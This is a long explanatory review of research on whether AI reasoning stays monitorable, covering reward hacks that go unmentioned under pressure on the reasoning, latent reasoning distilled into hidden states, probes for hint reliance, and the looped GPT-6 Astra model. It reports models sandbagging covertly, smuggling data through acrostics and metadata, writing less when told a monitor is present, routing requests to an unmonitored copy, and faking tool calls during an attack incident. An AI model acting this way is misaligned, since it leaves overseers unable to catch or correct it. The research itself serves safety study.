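Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

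If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. On that estimate, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The telltale terms fell much further than that, so the model probably also used fewer of them when it did disclose a hack. A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

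Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so the scoring presumably could no longer depend on it. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

Length pressure usually has a milder effect because its formulas treat all tokens alike, so the model has no special reason to drop an admission that a cue influenced it. Suppose the model could add a 20-token sentence admitting this. Under ThinkPrune, the sentence doesn't affect the score unless it pushes the answer past the limit. Under L1, it even raises the score slightly if the answer is below its target. Under GLP, with answers ranging from 200 to 1,000 tokens, it lowers the length term by 20/800 = 0.025, as would any other 20 tokens.

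This protection weakens as answers get shorter and more alike in length. If GLP's range shrinks to 40 tokens, the same sentence incurs a penalty of 0.5, and an admission that doesn't help the model reach the right answer is an obvious candidate for removal. The medical results under L1's shortest target fit this pattern, though L1 pushes for shorter answers in a different way.

In principle, a developer can easily penalize the length of a model's reasoning without putting pressure on its content. A length penalty needs only a token count, so the developer can hide the text from every part of training that judges what the model wrote. Google's measurements are a reason to verify that the text really is hidden, and to track hacks the model doesn't mention separately from those it does.

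## Reasoning distilled into hidden states

Distillation can remove the written reasoning altogether, whereas a length penalty leaves at least some for a monitor to read. The developer takes problems with worked solutions and trains a model to reach the same answers without writing out the steps.

The simplest version trains the model to answer straight after the question. A 2024 method called iCoT starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, then deletes a little more of that reasoning from the training examples in each round until none is left. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two alternatives on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. The small model GPT-2 scored 19.1% when trained on answers alone, 30.1% with iCoT and 44.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, iCoT scored 19.0%, below the 30.9% from training on answers alone.

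A model that answers directly has to finish the calculation before its first answer token. Latent reasoning gives the model extra passes by feeding its hidden states back in. Coconut, another 2024 method, trains a model to do this in stages, replacing written steps with hidden states one after another. It reached 34.1% with GPT-2. Shen and colleagues suspect that models forget part of what they learned as they move from stage to stage.

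### One model as teacher and student

Shen and colleagues' method, CODI, needs only one stage. The same network does two tasks on every training problem. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the reference reasoning and the answer. As the student, it reads the question, passes six hidden states forward, and then writes only the answer. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

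loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × matching loss

The teacher loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the reference reasoning and answer. The student loss is the same average, taken over the answer tokens only. If the correct answer is one token and the student gives it a probability of 0.5, the student loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11.

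The matching loss compares the two tasks at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has processed the full written reasoning, so its activations should contain the information needed to give the answer. At each layer, the program adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's activations, then averages these sums over the layers. If one layer held only two numbers, (2.0, −1.0) for the teacher and (1.5, −0.8) for the student, its sum would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The loss pulls the student towards the teacher, not the reverse.

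Removing the matching loss lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last step of the reference reasoning. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its activations would contain little for the student to learn from. Accuracy was 31.7% when they kept the last step.

CODI was almost as accurate as written reasoning with GPT-2. With Llama 3.2 1B, its accuracy was 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning, but it cut the time per problem from 0.73 to 0.27 seconds. It saved more time with models that normally reason in full sentences, cutting the time per problem from 1.62 to 0.27 seconds, while accuracy fell from 54.1% to 49.7%.

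Like the losses for one-step image generators, CODI's three losses measure the student's end result rather than the steps that led to it. None of them requires a particular hidden state to correspond to a particular step of reasoning.

### Giving each state a step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that this freedom can make training unstable. When they gave Coconut five hidden states, training sometimes collapsed, with accuracy as low as 12.5%. In a failed run, the states had become nearly identical, with an average distance between them of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. They seemed to hold numbers but almost no information about which operations to perform.

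SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second language model that receives one hidden state and has to write the matching step of the reference reasoning. Take a problem from the GSM8k data in which Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. From the first state, the decoder should write 10 × 3 = 30, from the second 5 × 8 = 40, and from the third 30 + 40 = 70. For step k, the added loss is

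step loss = −sum of ln p(token of step k | state k, earlier tokens of step k)

The decoder isn't given the question, so it can only get information about the crosswords from the hidden state. Training therefore pushes the main model to store each step in that state in a form the decoder can use. The developer removes the decoder before deployment, so it adds no computation to the deployed model. The developer can keep a copy to translate hidden states for a human reader.

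SIM-CoT also improved accuracy, raising Coconut's score with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%. Wei and colleagues report gains over CODI of 3.4, 1.5 and 3.0 points on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3.4-point gain is probably too high, because their own CODI run scored 52.7%, while Shen and colleagues had reported 55.6%, only half a point below SIM-CoT's 56.1%. On the largest model, SIM-CoT scored 64.1% and written reasoning scored 71.7%, so removing the text still reduced accuracy substantially.

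### Do the answers depend on the hidden states?

An overseer learns little from translating hidden states if the model would have given the same answer without them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding random noise, about 100 times as large as a typical state, just before the model answered. The paper also did this to the last token of written reasoning. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers.

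| Reasoning | GSM8k | GSM8k with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Written | 61.7% | 0.03% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

With its hidden states ruined, CODI solved about as many arithmetic problems as a model trained to answer directly, and it still solved almost every logic puzzle. SIM-CoT's arithmetic accuracy fell more, which is consistent with it relying more on its hidden states.

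The comparison with written reasoning is less informative than it looks. Guessing on ProsQA would score about 50%, so a score of 0.4% suggests the noise stopped the model from giving valid answers. The near-zero score on GSM8k may have the same cause.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used a gentler test, cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, CODI and Coconut models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden states as with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning before their answers stopped changing. On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of their reasoning.

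Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could each answer directly, after hidden states or after written reasoning. Because each model used the same weights for all three methods, differences in training could not explain differences in accuracy. On the logic puzzles, hidden states and direct answers scored within 0.4 points of each other. On arithmetic, hidden states ranged from 5.9 points better than direct answers to 2.4 points worse, and written reasoning beat them by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning may therefore come from training on worked solutions.

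### Turning hidden states back into text

At the end of an ordinary pass, a language model compares its final hidden state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the best matches get the highest probabilities. The logit lens applies this comparison to states that the model feeds back without producing a token. It needs no training and produces a ranked list of tokens for each state.

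Shen and colleagues used it on problems that CODI had solved correctly, looking for the reference solution's intermediate results among the top five tokens. The success rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe set a harder test by looking for complete solutions. Their program works backwards from the final answer, checking that the inputs to each calculation appear in an earlier state or in the question. Across four models, it found a valid solution for 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones. As a check, they searched for solutions borrowed from other problems. Even the best of five borrowed solutions turned up only 2–8% of the time, so the token lists were not so broad that any solution would fit.

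These rates depend on allowing the program to take numbers from the question. When every input had to appear in a hidden state, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. The lens also rarely showed operators such as plus or minus. For Carmen's puzzles, a reader might therefore see 30, 40 and 70 but have to work out which calculations produced them.

A second method from Dilgren and Wiegreffe works without a reference solution. It proposes a calculation that would give the decoded number, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes to match. If Carmen solved 4 crosswords instead of 3, for example, a decoded 30 should become 40. For Coconut with GPT-2, the method found and verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. With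 Llama, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. The method worked only on 460 selected problems, partly because each number had to be unique and fit in one token.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that even a verified solution may not be what produced the answer. Overwriting a hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes gives better evidence. Earlier work with this technique found that CODI's states can store intermediate results, as Ferreira and colleagues note in the study below. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) combines the logit lens with probes and other tools to study CODI on chains of calculations. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, it found intermediate results in tasks with fewer than three steps.

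A translation can also leave things out, because one hidden state may hold several possibilities. Cui and colleagues had an improved Coconut model reason with one hidden state and then continue in text, 100 times per problem. It wrote an average of 18.75 different next steps, compared with 3.68 when its first step was in text. Some of this variety may just be uncertainty, since a majority vote over the final answers was no more accurate with the hidden state than with a text first step. But a decoder that prints only one sentence for a state holding several possibilities would omit the others.

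All these models were trained on written solutions, which may be why their hidden states resemble words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens might fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from language.

### Catching a model that relies on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether improper influence on an answer can be noticed, which is a different task from recovering the steps of a sum. They asked each question twice, once as written and once with a hint, a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to the suggested one.

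The hints always gave the correct answer. If they had been wrong, a monitor could have done well just by checking whether the model's answer matched the hint, because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer without being prompted to. With correct hints, a model that answers 70 after a hint of 70 might have worked it out or copied it, and the monitor has only the run with the hint to judge from.

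Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k and on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. This was their accuracy at the start:

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with hint | Questions | Questions with hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 25.5% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 86.4% |
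| CODI | 55.5% | 30.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

Written reasoning more than doubled accuracy on arithmetic, and the latent models kept most of that gain. The model that answered directly did best on questions about everyday knowledge.

The hints lowered the latent models' accuracy on arithmetic by about 25 points, even though they gave the answer. To get enough cases where models relied on hints, Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on a mixture of questions with and without hints. Every model then scored at least 93% with a hint, while accuracy without one changed by no more than 2.4 points. They saved versions of the models throughout this training to compare monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees.

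The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. The second is a language model fine-tuned to detect reliance on the hint from the question and any text the monitored model produced. For the latent models, it could also use a translation of the hidden states, from either the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. The last monitor is a probe on the activations at the answer tokens. The table gives each monitor's average AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The values were calculated from the scores that Ferreira and colleagues report on other datasets and the changes from the original datasets, so rounding may affect the last digit.

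| Task and model | Answer matches hint | Visible text | Text plus logit lens | Text plus decoder | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, direct | 0.74 | 0.87 | – | – | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic, written | 0.58 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic, CODI | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.89 | – | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic, SIM-CoT | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Questions, direct | 0.58 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.94 |
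| Questions, written | 0.56 | 0.68 | – | – | 0.81 |
| Questions, CODI | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | – | 0.91 |
| Questions, SIM-CoT | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The probe was the most consistent monitor across tasks and kinds of reasoning, although it had no advantage for SIM-CoT on everyday knowledge. On arithmetic, the logit lens improved the text monitor for both latent models until it performed almost as well as the probe and close to the result for written reasoning. The logit lens didn't help on everyday knowledge, where the text monitor for CODI remained far behind the probe.

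Written reasoning helped the monitor on arithmetic because the models often contradicted themselves. When a model relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its own last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. In one case the calculation came to 80 and the model answered 60. The gap was smaller on everyday knowledge, where a model can find a plausible argument for many options. There, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option 26% of the time when the model relied on the hint and 7% of the time when it didn't. To confirm that such mismatches matter, Ferreira and colleagues swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions whenever the model had relied on the hint, and the monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

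SIM-CoT's decoder is meant to make hidden states readable, but its output was disappointing. On arithmetic it wrote well-formed but repetitive equations, and on everyday knowledge it produced stock sentences. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model answered correctly after a hint, but the decoder translated one of its hidden states as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". A decoder trained to write reasoning steps will write something that looks like one whatever the state contains, so fluent output isn't evidence that the translation is accurate.

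### What the probe may be detecting

The probe worked just as well on the model that answers directly, which has no intermediate reasoning. Its success therefore shows only that information about the hint's influence is still present when the model gives its answer, not that anyone can read latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes on the reasoning alone. These beat the text monitor for the latent models on arithmetic, but all the monitors restricted to reasoning did worse on everyday knowledge.

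Question difficulty could also explain some of the high scores more simply. Because every hint was correct, a model could rely on one only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. After fine-tuning, the models followed nearly every hint, so they relied on hints for almost all the questions they could not have solved unaided, and almost only for those. A monitor could then score well by recognising hard questions, which would explain how one that saw only the question and a bare answer reached 0.87 on arithmetic. Wrong hints would separate reliance from difficulty, but they would also make reliance too easy to spot from the answer.

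Results on new datasets give another reason for caution. When Ferreira and colleagues tested the monitors on a different set of arithmetic problems, the probes' scores fell by at most 0.05. On a different set of everyday questions, the score fell by 0.05, to 0.76, for written reasoning and by 0.06, to 0.88, for direct answers. It fell by 0.17, to 0.74, for CODI and by 0.25, to 0.53, for SIM-CoT, which is barely above chance. They conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the kind of reasoning. That fits the results on the original datasets, but on the new everyday questions the probes' scores fell much more for the latent models.

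### Problems nobody has labelled

Probes can also detect harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a GPT-2-sized latent model to reason this way about social situations, then fitted a separate probe to each of its six hidden states. The AUC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first state to 0.651 at the sixth, so monitoring only the last state would have missed most of the signal.

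In both studies, the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for and could label examples of it. Ramjee had built the behaviour into the model. Ferreira and colleagues labelled about 1,500 arithmetic problems and 1,090 everyday questions by running each with and without the hint. A developer who has never thought of hints as a problem would have no reason to make that comparison, and so no labels to train a probe on.

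Readable reasoning is easier to check. Someone who has never heard of the hint can see that a model calculated 80 but answered 60, and can investigate why. An off-the-shelf language model, with no training on labelled examples, scored 0.88 on the written arithmetic, although its instructions described the hint and the kinds of error to look for. It scored only 0.67 on everyday knowledge, so readable text doesn't guarantee detection either.

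Probes also require access to the model's activations. If a model reasons in hidden states, an outside auditor who can send questions and read replies sees only its answers. If a model reasons in text, the developer can choose to show the auditor that reasoning without sharing the weights.

A developer can recover some of the lost record by keeping the model and the original question. CODI produces its hidden states without randomness, so the developer can regenerate them later and apply a probe that didn't exist when the model first answered. They would still need examples of the behaviour to train the probe.

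Such probes may also stop working over time. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, and leave open whether latent states would still reveal reliance on hints after reinforcement learning. Their models had 1 billion parameters and used six hidden states for short problems. A larger model working through a long task in hidden states could do much more reasoning that no existing probe covers.

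## Looped hidden computation in a deployed model: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

Unlike CODI and its relatives, GPT-6 Astra is a commercial product, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Press reports say it also does some reasoning by passing hidden states back through its own layers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much the looping contributed to this.

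### Looping through the same layers

The technique is recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes its activations through its layers once per token, while a looped model sends them through some of the layers several times. Let e be what the first layers make of the text, s the hidden state, and R the repeated block of layers. With r loops, the model computes

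s₁ = R(s₀, e), s₂ = R(s₁, e), …, sᵣ = R(sᵣ₋₁, e)

and the last layers turn sᵣ into token probabilities.

Suppose a text says that Ann reports to Bob, Bob to Carla and Carla to Dev, and a user asks who is three levels above Ann. If the block can follow one link per pass, the first pass finds Bob, the second Carla and the third Dev, so the model can write "Dev" straight away. With only one pass per token, it would have to write "Bob" and "Carla" first, and a monitor could read them.

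*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that long chains of serial reasoning in a standard transformer must pass through text. Within a pass, each layer can build on the layers below it, but information from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down. Looping raises that limit without adding layers.

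Looping layers saves memory, but each extra loop adds computation to every token. For example, a model with 10 opening layers, 20 looped layers and 10 closing layers stores the weights of 40 layers. With four loops, it does the computation of 10 + 4 × 20 + 10 = 100 layers. The developer saves computation if the looped model performs as well as a larger one, or if it needs to write fewer tokens. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial attraction as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

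Recurrent depth is an architecture rather than a form of distillation, so it needs no teacher. The developer builds the loop into the network and trains the network with it. Unlike CODI, a looped model can still write out reasoning of any length. Its output still has ordinary token probabilities, and a probe could read the activations from each loop, though a probe fitted to one loop might not work on another. Overseers risk losing the reasoning text, since the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

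### What the press reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The Information broke the story on September 1, 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that OpenAI was using recurrent depth and that models like Astra would therefore reveal less of their thinking. The article said that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned that developers might adopt the technique and take it much further. Many of the first reactions missed this distinction between Astra and what developers might build later.

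Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours later that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's post.

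Other OpenAI researchers went a little further, saying the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a frontier-scale recurrent model would be among the darkest of the AI era, and that "this day is not today". His statement is hard to reconcile with the reporting unless he meant a model that reasons mostly in hidden states.

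OpenAI has publicly stated an upper limit on depth and reported a fall in monitorability. The claim that the model uses recurrence comes from an anonymous source, and OpenAI's staff have in effect accepted it. Their September statements did not include the number of loops, which layers repeat, or how deep GPT-5.6 Sol was by comparison. Those statements also covered only the models of September, so they don't establish how much looping a later release such as GPT-6.2 Astra uses.

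The ceiling rules out the most alarming readings. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the number), Astra could do up to 200 steps in a row per token, while 1,000 tokens of written reasoning would allow up to 200,000. Anything that needs a very long chain of steps therefore still has to go through text. But the ceiling doesn't limit how much useful work a well-trained model can fit into each step.

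### What a monitor can still read

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on the company's monitorability tests. Each model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer or whether it tried to cheat on a coding problem. The monitor, another copy of Sol, sees the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or everything. The score is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. This score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, as does the one Lewis-Lim and colleagues used.

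Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths when they saw only the reasoning. They also scored lower on Astra when they saw everything, but higher when they saw only actions.

Most of the loss occurs because Astra writes less. Its reasoning often leaves out or weakens the evidence that the monitor needs, and is empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. The gap was especially large at medium effort, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter. When OpenAI compared long texts of similar length, the gap largely closed on three tests, including one where the model smuggles out confidential data and one where it can cheat on impossible coding tasks.

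The gap did not close on two other tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which a patient's opinion could sway the answer. Astra's answers shifted with the planted influence, but its reasoning looked like an independent argument. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw much the same thing with medical cues in their most compressed models. Longer reasoning doesn't help here because the extra text the monitor gets still leaves out the real influence.

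Astra scored better on actions partly because it was worse at hiding what it did. In the smuggling test, both models got the same confidential figures out, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. On two other tests the improvement was real, since Astra more often disclosed in its final answers that it had used the hint.

### Control over the text

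Monitoring also relies on models being bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tests this by adding an instruction to a problem, such as avoiding certain words in the reasoning. When told to alternate capital and lowercase letters, Sol stopped writing prose, while Astra followed the instruction. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it had to answer, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the correct answer.

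The table gathers the main comparisons from the system card, which includes results that the UK's AI Security Institute obtained before the release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, texts of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers a monitor caught from the reasoning, when told to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |
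| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved half the time without writing, in human time (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The third row concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Sol's reasoning revealed the sandbagging even when the instructions also said to avoid detection, but Astra's usually did not. Even with the full record, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

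OpenAI had asked for concealment in those experiments. Another experiment is more worrying because it included no such request. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all. A monitor that also had access to the actions still caught every attack.

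OpenAI found a limit to what Astra can hide. It asked the model to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, using problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to the full record always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra can't disguise long reasoning, so the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

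Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, objects that this does not follow. A model could write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan, which would be useful even if a monitor read them, and work out the rest unwritten. The mathematics test can't rule this out, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics and every line of the calculation was irrelevant to the programming job, whereas most of the reasoning in a sabotage task would look like ordinary engineering. In a similar example from OpenAI, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model, described the change as a narrow test alongside genuine work, and got past a monitor that saw everything. Such cases were rare, and evasion of that monitor was close to zero overall.

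### Forty minutes of mathematics without writing

Researchers use a time horizon to measure how much a model can work out without a chain of thought. They give the model problems with known typical human solving times, forbid written reasoning, and fit a curve of its success rate against those times. The horizon is the human solving time at which the curve falls to 50%.

The AI Security Institute first estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra, but warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. In December the institute published a wider assessment. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning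 when told to, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a separate estimate that covers more than mathematics. It tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks, with an instruction to answer at once and no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which made the horizon hard to calculate because too few tasks were hard enough to show where its success falls off. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave an implausible horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of very long tasks, on which Astra was assumed to score zero, reduced this to 19 minutes.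 The final estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

That agrees with the institute's figures, but the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary tasks. With three sets of them instead of ten, the central estimate is about twice as high. The 50% criterion also makes the model look more capable than a stricter one would. On the same curve that gives 19 minutes, the length of task that Astra gets right 80% of the time is only 1.5 minutes. A model carrying out a plan without writing anything down would need to get several steps right in a row, so the 80% figure may be more relevant to covert action. A 40-minute competition problem is also not equivalent to 40 minutes of a person thinking about how to escape detection.

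Even so, the jump is large. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, at roughly three minutes and found that such horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, going from 3 minutes to 30 should take 3.3 years, but Astra did it within months. The GPT-5.5 estimate also has a wide interval, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. But Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.5, since it did at least as well on 33 of 37 task sets, by an average of almost 20 percentage points.

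### Recurrence or a more capable model?

OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor mainly because it is more capable. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and denied that changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning had caused it. Pachocki gave three reasons: models now reason in settings where thinking blends into messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and better pretraining makes them smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

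Korbak also reported that Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. A model's architecture normally stays the same during such training, so the loop can't by itself explain the rise, though it may have helped training produce it. Korbak found that across a few generations of models, this control correlates strongly with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlation can't separate the causes.

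Mowshowitz would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability, which leaves a large part of the jump unexplained. The rest could come from recurrence, accidental pressure on the reasoning during training, or pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought. Mowshowitz also thinks the losses are concentrated in tests where the model has something to hide. OpenAI's comparison by length partly contradicts this, because the gap largely closed on the smuggling and cheating tests when both models wrote at length, though it remained on destructive actions.

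If looping were an important cause, the largest gains should be on tasks that need many steps in sequence. The task-by-task results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* allow a rough check. These are some of the scores without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of links | 63% | 100% |
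| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Linguistics puzzles | 31% | 52% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The post lists 12 task sets as requiring serial reasoning. Astra gained an average of 34 points on those and 13 on the other 25. Extra depth would produce this pattern, and following a chain of links is almost exactly the Ann-to-Dev example. But GPT-5.5 was already close to 100% on several of the other sets, so they had little room to improve. Gains also varied among the serial tasks. Astra gained only 6 points on sudoku, which needs long chains of deduction. A better-trained model of the same depth might also learn to do more per pass.

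In another result from the post, adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. The numbers are fixed in advance, so the model can't use them to record intermediate results. They only give it more positions at which to compute in parallel. This suggests that unwritten reasoning can grow without more steps in sequence, in a looped model or an ordinary one.

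On this evidence, capability and training probably account for most of the change, and recurrence for an unknown part that could be larger than OpenAI's wording suggests. The system card's comparison can't separate these effects because the two finished models differ in far more than their loops. A direct test would be to train two models that are identical except for the loop, then compare their time horizons and monitorability. Running Astra with fewer loops would take much less compute, but a network trained to loop might then fail for unrelated reasons.

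The cause matters less for monitoring Astra today than for designing its successor. OpenAI's results suggest that running the model at higher effort, so that it writes more, would restore much of what the monitor lost under ordinary conditions, but would give up some of the model's efficiency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a simulated test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI does not credit this improvement to looping either.

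The AI Security Institute found that Astra's raw reasoning is also more compressed than Sol's and has more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although it was still generally possible to follow. Outside testers usually see only summaries of that reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

### Is readable reasoning worth defending?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote after the first report that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He mainly feared that a developer with a working loop could raise the number of passes until the model reasons almost entirely in hidden states. Greenblatt had helped to investigate an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Those models had also tampered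 with their own records by faking tool calls. Greenblatt argued that, with enough hidden reasoning, the models could have built a consistent false account without leaving any trace of the planning.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because competitors might copy and extend the technique. Pachocki's figure reassured some critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but said developers were already in something of a race to the bottom.

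A researcher posting as xuan, who thought the alarm excessive, pointed out that a little looping does much the same as adding more layers. Doubling a model's layers would also let it compute more without writing anything down, and probably nobody would call that a red line. But loops are easier to add, because doubling the layers roughly doubles the weights that the developer has to store and train, while doubling the loops adds none. Training with many loops may be difficult, and xuan expected that to keep the number down. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was similarly untroubled by a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but worried that it could lead to models with many loops.

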